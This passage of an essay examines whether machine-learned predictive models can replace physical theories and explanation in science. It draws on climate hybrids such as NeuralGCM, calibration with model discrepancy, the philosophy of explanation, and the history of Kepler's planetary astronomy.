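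Adding δ to the fit partly helps. O'Hagan represented it by a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with no fixed formula. Predictions at x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, became accurate and improved with more measurements. The estimate of θ became much less certain, as it should have, but still missed the true value. Predictions at x = 6, outside the range, did not improve with more data.

The parameter and the structural error are confounded, as they were when a false value of g made the pendulum formula fit. At x = 4 the true output is 2.167. An efficiency of 0.65 fits perfectly if δ is −0.433, and so does 0.5 if δ is +0.167. Choosing between them takes outside knowledge. Friction can only reduce the output, it has no effect at zero effort, and the loss increases with effort. O'Hagan builds these facts into δ and argues that knowing more about the structural error gives a better chance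 of finding the true parameter. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) gives a teaching example in which modelling the error brings the estimate close to the truth, though the conditions may be more favourable than in practice.

The learned corrections to DFT have the same form as Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation. The calculated energy is η, and the random forest of Gong and colleagues estimates δ. The random forest is unreliable for compounds unlike those in its data, as the simple machine example at x = 6 would lead us to expect.

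### Adequate for which purpose?

Nearly every working model contains assumptions that its makers know to be false, so asking whether a model is true is not a helpful way to judge it. Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, has argued for judging a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as on how closely the model resembles the world. Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2024) lists fitness for purpose as one of several ways to define a model's quality, alongside accurate and comprehensive representation.

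Climate scientists already judge models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) discusses their decision to give some of the latest models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. A model that responds too strongly to greenhouse gases can still be useful for something else.

By this standard, DFT was still adequate for comparing oxides, even though machine-learned models predicted formation energies better. ECMWF's single forecast was also still the better guide to record heat where protecting against it cost little.

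Sometimes the purpose is to test the theory, and then a learned model cannot replace the theory. 4gravitons' *Getting It Right vs Getting It Done* explains that particle physicists predict collisions to find out whether the Standard Model agrees with experiment, not to know the results in advance. They must therefore know that the calculation respects the Standard Model, and a network with millions of fitted parameters gives no such assurance. By the same reasoning, AlphaFold is much less useful to a biologist who wants to confirm a theory of folding than to one who needs a protein's shape.

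One objection to judging something by its adequacy for a purpose is that its makers often do not know what others will use it for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises this about processed data, using an example from research on microbes, and argues that the separation between makers and users can make adequacy a poor standard. ERA5 has the same problem, since it is good enough to train a model of hurricane tracks but not of hurricane strength. The objection is practical, because someone still has to check the data against the new purpose, and that will usually have to be the user.

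### When the less accurate theory is the better choice

A purpose often includes conditions that may change. Suppose someone must choose between the textbook pendulum formula and the fitted line for a 60° swing, without knowing whether the pendulum will be on the Earth or the Moon. On Earth the formula is off by 0.147 s and the line by 0.005 s. On the Moon the formula is off by 0.361 s and the line by 3.140 s. If p is the chance of a lunar swing, the expected errors are

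- formula: 0.147(1 − p) + 0.361p
- line: 0.005(1 − p) + 3.140p

The formula and the line are equally good choices when p is about 5%. Above that, the formula is better, even though the line easily beats it in any test on Earth. If the penalty for an error grows with the square of the error, the formula is better when p is above about 0.2%.

In practice, a third option may be to use the learned model and watch for signs of change. Suppose a reservoir operator has two models of river flow. In a climate like the past, decisions based on the learned model lose £1 million a year and those based on the physical theory lose £3 million. In a changed climate, the learned model's losses rise to £10 million a year and the theory's to £4 million. Suppose also that a monitoring system would detect the change 80% of the time, with no false alarms, and that the operator would then switch to the theory.

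| Chance that the climate has changed | Learned model | Theory | Learned model with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.90m | £3.10m | £1.42m |
| 25% | £3.25m | £3.25m | £2.05m |
| 40% | £4.60m | £3.40m | £2.68m |

Without monitoring, the theory has the lower expected loss once the chance of change exceeds 25%. Monitoring raises that threshold to 62.5%, so a good warning system can matter more than the choice between the two models.

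An ordinary held-out test measures losses only for a climate like the past. Losses for other climates are much harder to estimate and can be large. In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) recalls a model trained on explosives and propellants that predicted a high explosive energy for a sugar molecule. Elton concludes that deep learning will never be able to do certain kinds of extrapolation. The cyclone experiments support a narrower conclusion, since a network trained without strong storms from one ocean could still predict them there if its training data included strong storms from another.

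A physical theory does not necessarily lose less accuracy than a machine-learned model when conditions change. For example, a river model whose parameters compensate for structural error in today's climate may also fail in a warmer one.

### Hybrid models

If a theory transfers well and a learned model fits well, an obvious compromise is to combine them. One kind of hybrid corrects the theory's finished output, as the learned corrections to DFT do. Another puts the learned part inside the equations. The best-known example is NeuralGCM, a model of the atmosphere that Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, introduced at Google. In outline, it calculates the rate of change of the atmospheric state x as

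dx/dt = P(x) + N(x),

where P contains the equations for large-scale flow and N is a neural network that supplies the effects of clouds, radiation and everything else too small for the grid.

The developers wrote P so that a computer can calculate how a small change in any of the network's parameters would alter the forecast many steps later, which let them train the network while it was running inside the model. According to *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability* (2025), training began with 6-hour forecasts and gradually extended to 5 days. This kind of training penalizes corrections that look accurate over one step but make the forecast inaccurate when the equations act on them repeatedly.

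The method also allows training on observations that the equations do not produce directly. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, trained a version on satellite measurements of rain. With a grid spacing of 2.8° (about 310 km at the equator), it simulated rainfall substantially better than existing climate models, the ERA5 reanalysis and a global model fine enough to represent individual cloud systems. It also forecast medium-range rainfall better than ECMWF's ensemble.

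NeuralGCM's speed makes very large ensembles practical. *Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires* (2026) reports 1,000 NeuralGCM simulations of the two months around the fires, each started from a very slightly different state.

It is harder to tell whether the equations make the model reliable in a warmer world. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) raised sea surface temperatures everywhere by 2°C and 4°C and compared NeuralGCM with seven physics-based climate models, which had run only the 4°C case.

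| Response per 1°C of sea-surface warming | Physics-based models, +4°C | NeuralGCM, +2°C | NeuralGCM, +4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of air near the surface | 1.05°C | 0.97°C | 0.75°C |
| Increase in rainfall | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

At +4°C, NeuralGCM warmed the air by about 3.0°C in total, compared with 4.2°C in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM does not represent land properly. Its southern jet stream also moved towards the equator, whereas in the physics-based models it moved towards the pole. These comparisons are with other models, since nobody has observed such a climate.

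NeuralGCM cooled the stratosphere too much when the sea warmed, probably because the network had learned to treat the warmer sea as the cause of the cooling. In the real record the stratosphere has cooled while the sea warmed, but mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and falling ozone, neither of which was an input to the network. The error arose in the learned part of the model, so the physical equations did not prevent it. The LSTMs for the Great Lakes made the same kind of mistake when they treated temperature as the cause of water loss.

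The learned part also makes the model less accurate outside its training years. For winter storms over the North Pacific, the model's error on a normalized scale was 0.45 in 1979–2000, before the training data began, and 0.38 in 1979–2020, which includes the training years.

The equations also do not guarantee an advantage over a fully learned model. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends*, compared NeuralGCM with ACE2, a neural network with no equations of motion, on regional climate trends from 1981 to 2014. Both reproduced the warming of the upper tropical atmosphere, which physics-based models exaggerate. The researchers were surprised that ACE2 was the best of all the models at reproducing warming near the surface across most latitudes and at different heights outside the tropics.

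This is weaker evidence than a true forecast of climate change. All the models received the observed sea temperatures, which already reflect much of the warming, and NeuralGCM had trained on data from the whole period and ACE2 on data from about half of it. Still, both were trained to forecast a few hours or days ahead, so a correct 34-year trend was not guaranteed. Both models underestimated the increase in extreme heat in the southwestern United States.

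NeuralGCM's network learns whatever difference remains between the equations and ERA5. That difference includes both the effects of clouds and errors caused by the coarse grid, and nothing in the training separates them. A physicist therefore cannot treat the network as a theory of clouds.

Developers are now extending hybrids to the ocean. *NeuralOGCM* (2025) describes an ocean model that learns both the physical constants in its equations (θ) and a neural correction to those equations (δ), which makes it easy to confuse the two, as O'Hagan described. In November 2026 Google gave the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in computing credits, to turn NeuralGCM into an open tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The planned model, NeuralGCM+, will simulate the atmosphere and ocean together, and Ai2 plans to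 work on making it reliable in a warmer world.

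## Whether accurate prediction can replace explanation

A forecaster may not care that NeuralGCM's network is not a theory of clouds. Whether a scientist should care depends on what an explanation offers beyond a correct prediction, and philosophers have given several answers.

### Accounts of explanation

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. On this account an explanation is much like a prediction made after the fact. The trouble is that many deductions also work backwards. When the sun is at an angle α above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length

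s = h / tan α.

With the sun at 40°, a 10 m pole casts an 11.9 m shadow. The pole explains the shadow but not vice versa, even though anyone who measures the shadow can deduce the pole's height. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) uses this standard example to show why philosophers looked for more than deduction in an explanation.

Causal accounts require an explanation to identify what produced the outcome. In James Woodward's version, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Lengthening the pole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving a lamp doesn't change the pole. A falling barometer predicts storms well, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one. Mechanistic accounts also require an explanation to identify the parts of a system and what each part does. Unification accounts, which Michael Friedman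 and Philip Kitcher proposed, consider the whole body of knowledge and hold that the best explanations cover the most phenomena with the fewest principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* covers most of these accounts, none of which has won general agreement.

A learned model fits the deductive account of explanation poorly. Computing an output from fixed parameters resembles deduction, but the parameters summarize particular data and may not hold elsewhere. A network trained on flagpoles would also predict a flagpole's height from its shadow as readily as the reverse, although the shadow doesn't explain the height.

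The interventionist account is more promising for learned models because researchers can apply its test without looking inside the network. They change a cause and check whether the prediction changes as it should. Pangu-Weather did well on this test. When Hakim and Masanam lowered the pressure in one region, its predicted winds turned as the Earth's rotation requires. The co-folding models that still placed ATP in a blocked pocket did badly.

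Learned models can also unify separate cases to some extent. One LSTM covered 531 river basins that hydrologists had modelled one at a time. But it needed many thousands of parameters, and none of them connects river flow with anything outside hydrology.

### How false theories explain

Hempel required the statements of laws and circumstances in an explanation to be true. Simplified theories rely on idealizing assumptions that are false, so by that standard hardly any of them explain anything. Several philosophers have concluded that the standard is wrong.

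Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that the fundamental laws explain a great deal but describe few real situations correctly. Each law gives the effect of a single cause acting alone, which rarely happens in nature. Catherine Elgin calls useful idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" because they draw attention to features that the real system shares with the model. Angela Potochnik holds that idealizations let a scientist pick out one causal pattern from the many at work in the same event. Which pattern is worth picking out depends on what the scientist wants to know.

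The formula for a pendulum's period, for example, ignores air drag and amplitude, and does not include the mass of the weight. Someone who knows the formula knows that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, whatever it is made of and whichever planet it is on. A simulation that tracked every molecule of air would be more accurate, but each run would give only the period of one pendulum, and somebody would still have to work out which inputs mattered.

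Physicists often describe their own work this way. Smidt (2026) writes in *Physics Is Different* that universal laws are rarely enough alone and that a good simplified model shows which interactions matter. One of Smidt's examples is the Ising model, which treats a magnet as a grid of arrows that can point only up or down. No real magnet is this simple, but the model captures the essentials of how a material changes abruptly from one state to another.

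A simplified theory can also omit something important. The usual Coulomb calculation leaves out the roughness of faults and the effect of passing seismic waves, and the aftershocks in stress shadows suggest that at least one of these matters. Leaving out a factor helps to explain a pattern only if the factor makes little difference to it, a condition central to Michael Strevens's account of explanation. Checking this condition takes data, and an accurate learned model can help by showing how much of the outcome the theory fails to predict. The learned model itself isn't selective in this way, because its training keeps any detail that reduces the error, whether or not the detail has anything to do with the cause.

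### The case for putting prediction first

The statistician Leo Breiman made a famous case for prediction in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Statisticians in one culture assume that a particular kind of process produced the data and estimate its parameters. Those in the other treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought about 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and that this had led to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions.

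Breiman mainly argues that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model, and apply to nature only if the model imitates nature well. Accuracy on held-out data is the best general check of that. A model that predicts badly is not an explanation just because people can understand it.

O'Hagan's machine with friction partly supports this, since trusting the simple theory led to the wrong efficiency. But it also shows a limit to Breiman's check, because the wrong efficiency could predict better than the true one. Breiman pointed out that many models can predict equally well while implying different accounts of which inputs matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The effect makes any single account of which inputs matter doubtful, including one taken from the most accurate model.

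Some philosophers go further and treat theories purely as instruments for prediction. This view, called instrumentalism, is old in astronomy. In an unsigned preface to Copernicus's 1543 book, the theologian Andreas Osiander wrote that astronomical hypotheses need not be true, or even probable, as long as the calculations agree with observation.

Bas van Fraassen's more careful view, constructive empiricism, set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), grants that a theory of electrons is literally true or false, but holds that accepting it only requires believing that it is correct about everything observable. For van Fraassen, explaining is something people do with a theory, and what counts as a good answer depends on who is asking. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) describes the question as always having the form "why this rather than the alternatives?", with the context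 determining which kind of reason is relevant. The owner of a pendulum clock that runs slow wants to hear that warm weather has lengthened the rod, not that the Earth's gravity is weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, the view is still highly influential but has not gained many adherents.

Constructive empiricism also gives learned models less support than it appears to. Van Fraassen's standard covers "everything observable", which includes the future and places where nobody has looked. A high score on held-out data gives a constructive empiricist no reason to accept a model there. The straight line fitted to two pendulum swings fails the standard because its predictions would be observably wrong on the Moon.

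### The case for putting explanation first

Hogg and Villar argue that machine learning involves a worldview in which "only the data exist". People who train networks judge them by their predictions and care little about what is inside. They readily replace a 23-layer network with a 42-layer one, and they often stop training before the parameters reach an optimum. In physics, by contrast, forces, energies and wave functions exist as well as data, and the most important discoveries concern such things, which nobody observes directly.

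Very different sets of parameters can give exactly the same predictions. In the aftershock network, for example, reordering the 50 neurons of one layer, along with their connections, does not change the output, and there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ such orderings. The value of any one parameter therefore has no meaning on its own, whereas the g in the pendulum formula is also the acceleration of a falling stone.

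Hogg and Villar also give the example of the expanding universe. Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason found around 1930 that more distant galaxies recede faster, which let astronomers predict redshifts that nobody had measured. But astronomers cared about the finding because they learned from it about the age and history of the universe, and because it confirmed a prediction of general relativity. A network that predicted redshifts equally well would not have been an important discovery.

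The argument is persuasive for cosmology, but it applies less widely than it seems to, because Hogg and Villar restrict natural science to work whose main aim is understanding. They set aside practical questions, such as which catalysts would help turn biomass into fuel, and admit that this is "a bit unfair". Their definition would presumably also exclude flood warnings and hurricane track forecasts. They also recommend machine learning for the parts of a scientific problem that nobody needs to understand, such as the quirks of an instrument. A flexible model can be the cautious choice for those parts because it imposes fewer assumptions.

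Posner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of explanation. Scientists explain by reusing a small set of mechanisms in many situations, but ordinary training rewards only accurate output and doesn't encourage models to form such a set. Posner and colleagues propose building learned models out of reusable mechanisms from the start, each consisting of entities and a rule for how they change. This is so far a design, and its value depends on whether anyone can build such models without losing the accuracy that made learned models attractive.

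### Positions in between

Shmueli showed that a wrong model can predict better than the right one, which suggests treating explanation and prediction as separate goals. A researcher might then keep two models and use the predictive one to find out how much the explanatory one misses.

Heather Douglas argued in 2009 that prediction and explanation depend on each other. An explanation helps people think of new predictions, and testing those predictions shows whether the explanation is more than a plausible story. On this view, a field that stopped explaining would soon run short of good ideas about what to test.

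In a 2021 article on social science, Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues proposed a way to combine explanation and prediction. They sorted studies by whether the study estimates the effect of a particular cause or predicts outcomes, and by whether it deals with existing or changed conditions. They called for more integrative modelling, which predicts outcomes under changed conditions while taking causes into account. Most of the held-out tests of rivers, crystals and weather described earlier kept conditions much the same. The tests that warmed a basin or altered a binding site come closer to integrative modelling.

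A separate dispute concerns opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a network arrives at its output. Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. In one of Sullivan's examples, a network recognizes skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease, so the network can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. Another network supposedly inferred people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, but the evidence for any real connection was far weaker. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, notes that for Sullivan the same evidence turns an account of how something could happen into an account of how it actually does.

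Sullivan's argument explains why a theory's transparency is not enough. The Coulomb formula is fully transparent, but the evidence linking its stress shadows to real aftershocks is weak. Opacity still matters in practice because it makes link uncertainty harder to reduce. Researchers could change the Coulomb formula's assumptions one at a time to see which failed, but with a network they can change only the inputs because they have no list of assumptions to work through.

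Eamon Duede argues that scientists can safely use opaque models at an earlier stage of research, to suggest hypotheses, because the origin of an idea does not matter if they can justify it independently. In 2021, for example, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of knots from others, looked at which inputs it relied on, and then proved a theorem about the relationship. The proof does not depend on the network. Smidt describes a similar case in physics, in which a computer search found dozens of new layouts for gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than current next-generation designs. Physicists can check each layout by simulating it, regardless of how the search found it.

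Mel Andrews disputes the idea that machine learning learns from data without any theory, a premise its admirers and critics often share. In Oh's summary of the argument, theory already shapes what researchers choose to investigate and measure. Most of the learned models in the earlier sections also took inputs, training data or design features from physics, so few of those cases, if any, tested theory against theory-free data.

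Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of its target if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities more compactly than a list of the data, is reliably connected to the target, and supports good predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees, and a system that only memorizes has none. Freeborn thinks that networks themselves often have some understanding, but that it is fractured. Their internal variables do not correspond to the natural variables of the target, and their competence is spread over many fragments that each work locally.

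The fragments are literal in one common type of network, whose output is made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Training moves the pieces until they approximate the right surface. Freeborn's definition is deliberately minimal and is not meant to cover the causal understanding scientists usually want. Anyone who thinks understanding requires a person will see it as a definition of something else. The definition is still useful because it makes the claim testable. A fractured model should produce different answers to the same underlying question in different parts of its range.

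### Ptolemy, Copernicus and Kepler

The history of planetary astronomy is a good test of these positions because prediction and explanation advanced at different times. Hogg and Villar write that Ptolemy's model predicted new data as accurately as Kepler's, and that scientists preferred Kepler's because it fitted other new ideas. Historians of astronomy disagree that the two models were equally accurate.

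In Ptolemy's system, from about AD 150, the Earth is at rest and each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle, the deferent. Copernicus put the Sun near the centre and made the Earth a planet. Astronomers predicted planetary positions with printed tables. *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, in Inference, explains that the Alfonsine tables used Ptolemy's theory and that Erasmus Reinhold computed the Prutenic tables of 1551 from Copernicus's book. In August 1593 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe checked both sets of tables against the position of Mars, and *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (Gingerich, 2011) gives the figures.

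| | Longitude of Mars | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonsine tables (Ptolemy) | 351° 26′ | +5° 18½′ |
| Tycho's observation | 346° 7½′ | – |
| Prutenic tables (Copernicus) | 342° 0′ | −4° 7½′ |

The full Moon is about half a degree wide, so both tables were wrong by at least eight Moon widths. This was an unusually bad month, but Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, compared sixteenth-century predictions with modern calculations and found that the largest errors were about the same before and after Copernicus. Copernicus's system also needed 18 circles for the motions in longitude, compared with 15 in Ptolemy's, so it was no simpler in its details.

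Gingerich reports that Kepler cut the largest error for Mars from nearly 5° to about half a degree, and then to about 2′, about 150 times smaller. The University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables* reports that the positions in Kepler's tables of 1627 were around thirty times better than those in earlier and competing tables. This smaller factor is presumably a general figure for all the planets, not for the largest error for Mars. Hogg and Villar's claim is therefore wrong about Kepler, though it would be about right for Copernicus.

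A sixteenth-century astronomer who cared only about accuracy had no reason to prefer Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. But Copernicus offered a more unified account of the planets' motions. Planets normally drift eastward against the stars but periodically reverse direction for some weeks. In Copernicus's system, this happens when the Earth and another planet pass each other on their orbits, so the same motion of the Earth accounts for every planet's reversals. His system also fixed the relative sizes of the orbits, which astronomers using Ptolemy's system could scale separately for each planet.

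A small calculation shows what the fixed sizes were worth. Mars's epicycle is about two thirds the size of its deferent, which for Copernicus means that Mars's orbit is about one and a half times the size of the Earth's. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (2015) works out the sizes that Ptolemy's numbers imply for all five planets. In 1619 Kepler published his third law, which relates a planet's period P in years to the size a of its orbit, measured in Earth orbits:

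P = a^(3/2).

The next table applies the law to Ptolemy's numbers.

| Planet | Orbit size from Ptolemy's numbers | Period from Kepler's law (years) | Ptolemy's period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.375 | 0.230 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.719 | 0.610 | 0.615 |
| Mars | 1.519 | 1.872 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.217 | 11.92 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.231 | 28.05 | 29.49 |

All five periods agree to within 5%. The pattern had been in Ptolemy's fitted numbers for more than fourteen centuries, but nobody could have found it by treating the orbits as separate curves with no common scale, even by improving the fit for each planet.

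Explanation also led Kepler to the better predictions. In Copernicus's model, every planet except the Earth moved faster when it was nearer the Sun. Kepler believed that the Sun drove the planets, so an exception for the Earth made no physical sense to him. According to Gingerich, Kepler moved the Earth's orbit to remove the exception, then confirmed the change with Tycho's observations of Mars at intervals of 687 days, when Mars was back at the same point in its orbit but the Earth was not. Moving the orbit removed the error of nearly 5°.

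Kepler's circular orbit for Mars still left an error of 8′ in the planet's position as seen from the Sun. Tycho's observations were usually accurate to 2′, so Kepler took the error seriously and gave up circular orbits. Several oval curves fitted as well as the ellipse. Kepler chose the ellipse because the Sun lies at one of its two focuses, which made a physical cause easier to imagine. When the astronomer David Fabricius matched the same observations with a set of circles, Kepler rejected the result for having no physical basis.

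Kepler's physics lacked the concept of inertia and was badly wrong, so an instrumentalist can reply that it was only a lucky source of good guesses. But Kepler's belief in physical causes led him to change the model of the Earth's orbit, and comparing tables in 1600 could not have shown anyone the need for that change. Precise observations then forced him to correct the idea. This history fits Douglas's picture, in which explanation and prediction depend on each other, much better than it supports one over the other.

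### A network that stopped at Kepler

Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted planets' orbits, but its predictions implied a different, incorrect force law for each sample of solar systems. We would expect this pattern from a model with what Freeborn calls fractured understanding.

They tested how the network generalized from a few examples. For the solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces and had it predict the rest. A physicist who knew Newton's law would have needed hardly any examples, but the network's predictions were poor. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks' top choices were legal moves about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept roughly what it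 needed to choose legal moves, which was less than the whole board.

This failure can be avoided. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data with a network that had his laws of motion built in. Liu and colleagues built in much less. Using smoother inputs and noise in the training data, they varied how many past positions the network could use. They then tested how well a linear formula could read various quantities from the network's internal activity. The table gives the R² of the best reading.

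| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long memory predicted better because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose between the two networks by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the one that used Kepler's ellipses over the one that used Newton's forces.

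It is less surprising than it sounds that the short memory produced forces. For a small time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²,

where r is the position and a the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. A network that has only two positions to work with cannot predict well unless it computes something equivalent to a. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, the bend is about 0.04 units per step for a planet at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2, so the inverse-square law is there for the network to learn. But every planet in those simulations orbited the same fixed mass. The network could not have discovered how gravity depends on mass, which is the other half of Newton's law.

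A linear reading of this kind also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it, which is why Vafa and colleagues had avoided such readings. Liu and colleagues also had to know in advance that they were looking for forces. They acknowledge that a machine that could discover laws by itself would need a further way to search its own internal activity and record the results.

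### What an explanation is good for

An explanation's most obvious practical benefit is that it helps with new conditions, such as a pendulum on the Moon. Newton's law of gravitation also connects things that look unrelated, such as a pendulum's swing and the Moon's orbit. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as a pendulum in a laboratory. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.81/60², or 0.0027 m/s². Calculating the acceleration from the Moon's distance and its orbital period of 27.3 days gives the same figure. A learned model of pendulums and a learned model of orbits could both predict perfectly, and nobody comparing their parameters would notice that they described one force.

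Explanations also help with interventions, because they separate causes from things that accompany them. For the Great Lakes networks, that distinction came from the physics of evaporation, and more of the same data would not have provided it.

Explanation also helps researchers find errors, though this benefit gets less attention. Smidt notes that the errors of DFT are largely systematic. For instance, standard methods underestimate band gaps, the energies needed to free electrons in a semiconductor. Researchers who use DFT therefore know which results to distrust. When AlphaFold 3 still placed drugs in blocked pockets, its users had no similar way to know which predictions to distrust, and its confidence score often gave no sign of the error.

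Someone who puts prediction first might answer, with good reason, that these are all just more predictions, made under different conditions. On the interventionist account, if a model correctly predicted the result of every possible intervention, an explanation would add little except that a person could understand it. Such a model could be entirely opaque, and researchers might get closer to one by training on experiments as well as on passive records. But nobody can test every intervention, and an explanation gives a much stronger reason than past accuracy does to expect a particular result in an untested case. That reason is only as good as the explanation. A Coulomb map, for example, gives a reason to expect few earthquakes in the stress shadows, but earthquakes occur there too.

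### Can researchers extract explanations from a learned model?

If a network has learned something true about nature, researchers might be able to recover it. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to try. Interpreting a model can show that it relies on meaningful patterns rather than quirks of the data, reveal the source of its errors, and lead scientists to new concepts.

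Computers have long been able to find laws directly in data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s, rediscovered well-known laws by looking for ratios and products of measured quantities that stayed constant. Given orbit sizes and periods like those in the table of planets, such a search can find that P²/a³ is the same for every planet. The hard part is knowing which quantities to compare, and Copernicus first had to supply the sizes.

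With modern networks the results are mixed. Besides the orbit network, Posner and colleagues discuss two kinds of model:

- In models trained on protein sequences, researchers found internal features that match known binding sites and structural motifs.
- In models trained on the activity of genes in single cells, the internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. These models also did no better than simple baselines at predicting what happens when someone disturbs a gene.

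They conclude that interpretation is about "the *model*, not the *world*". No method of inspection can reveal a mechanism that training has not produced. Their conclusion fits the gene models and the orbit network well, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule. Features for binding sites appeared without anyone designing the training to produce them, as did the states that tracked snow in Kratzert's river network. In all these successes, however, scientists recognized something they already knew.

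Another problem is technical: most methods of interpretation replace the network with a simpler approximation, which may be unfaithful to it. Oh cites work by Bilodeau and colleagues proving that some popular methods for ranking a network's inputs by importance can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the network behaves. Oh still defends interpretation, arguing, much as Elgin does for idealization, that an approximate account can give real insight into a phenomenon if its users know its limits and test what it suggests. Perfect faithfulness to the network matters less, because the network is only a means of studying the phenomenon.

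That defence works only if the tests take place, and most predictive models cannot carry them out. As King points out, people choose the problem, the inputs and the measure of success for such a model. King's robot scientist, Adam, by contrast, represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in explicit logical form, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised its hypotheses. Automating the search for explanations therefore does not have to start from a predictive network.

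When an explanation does start from a machine-learned model, the last step is still an experiment on the phenomenon. A biologist who finds a feature in a network that seems to mark a binding site can mutate that site in a real protein and see whether the drug still binds. If it doesn't, that experiment is the evidence for the explanation, and the network helped the biologist choose which site to test.
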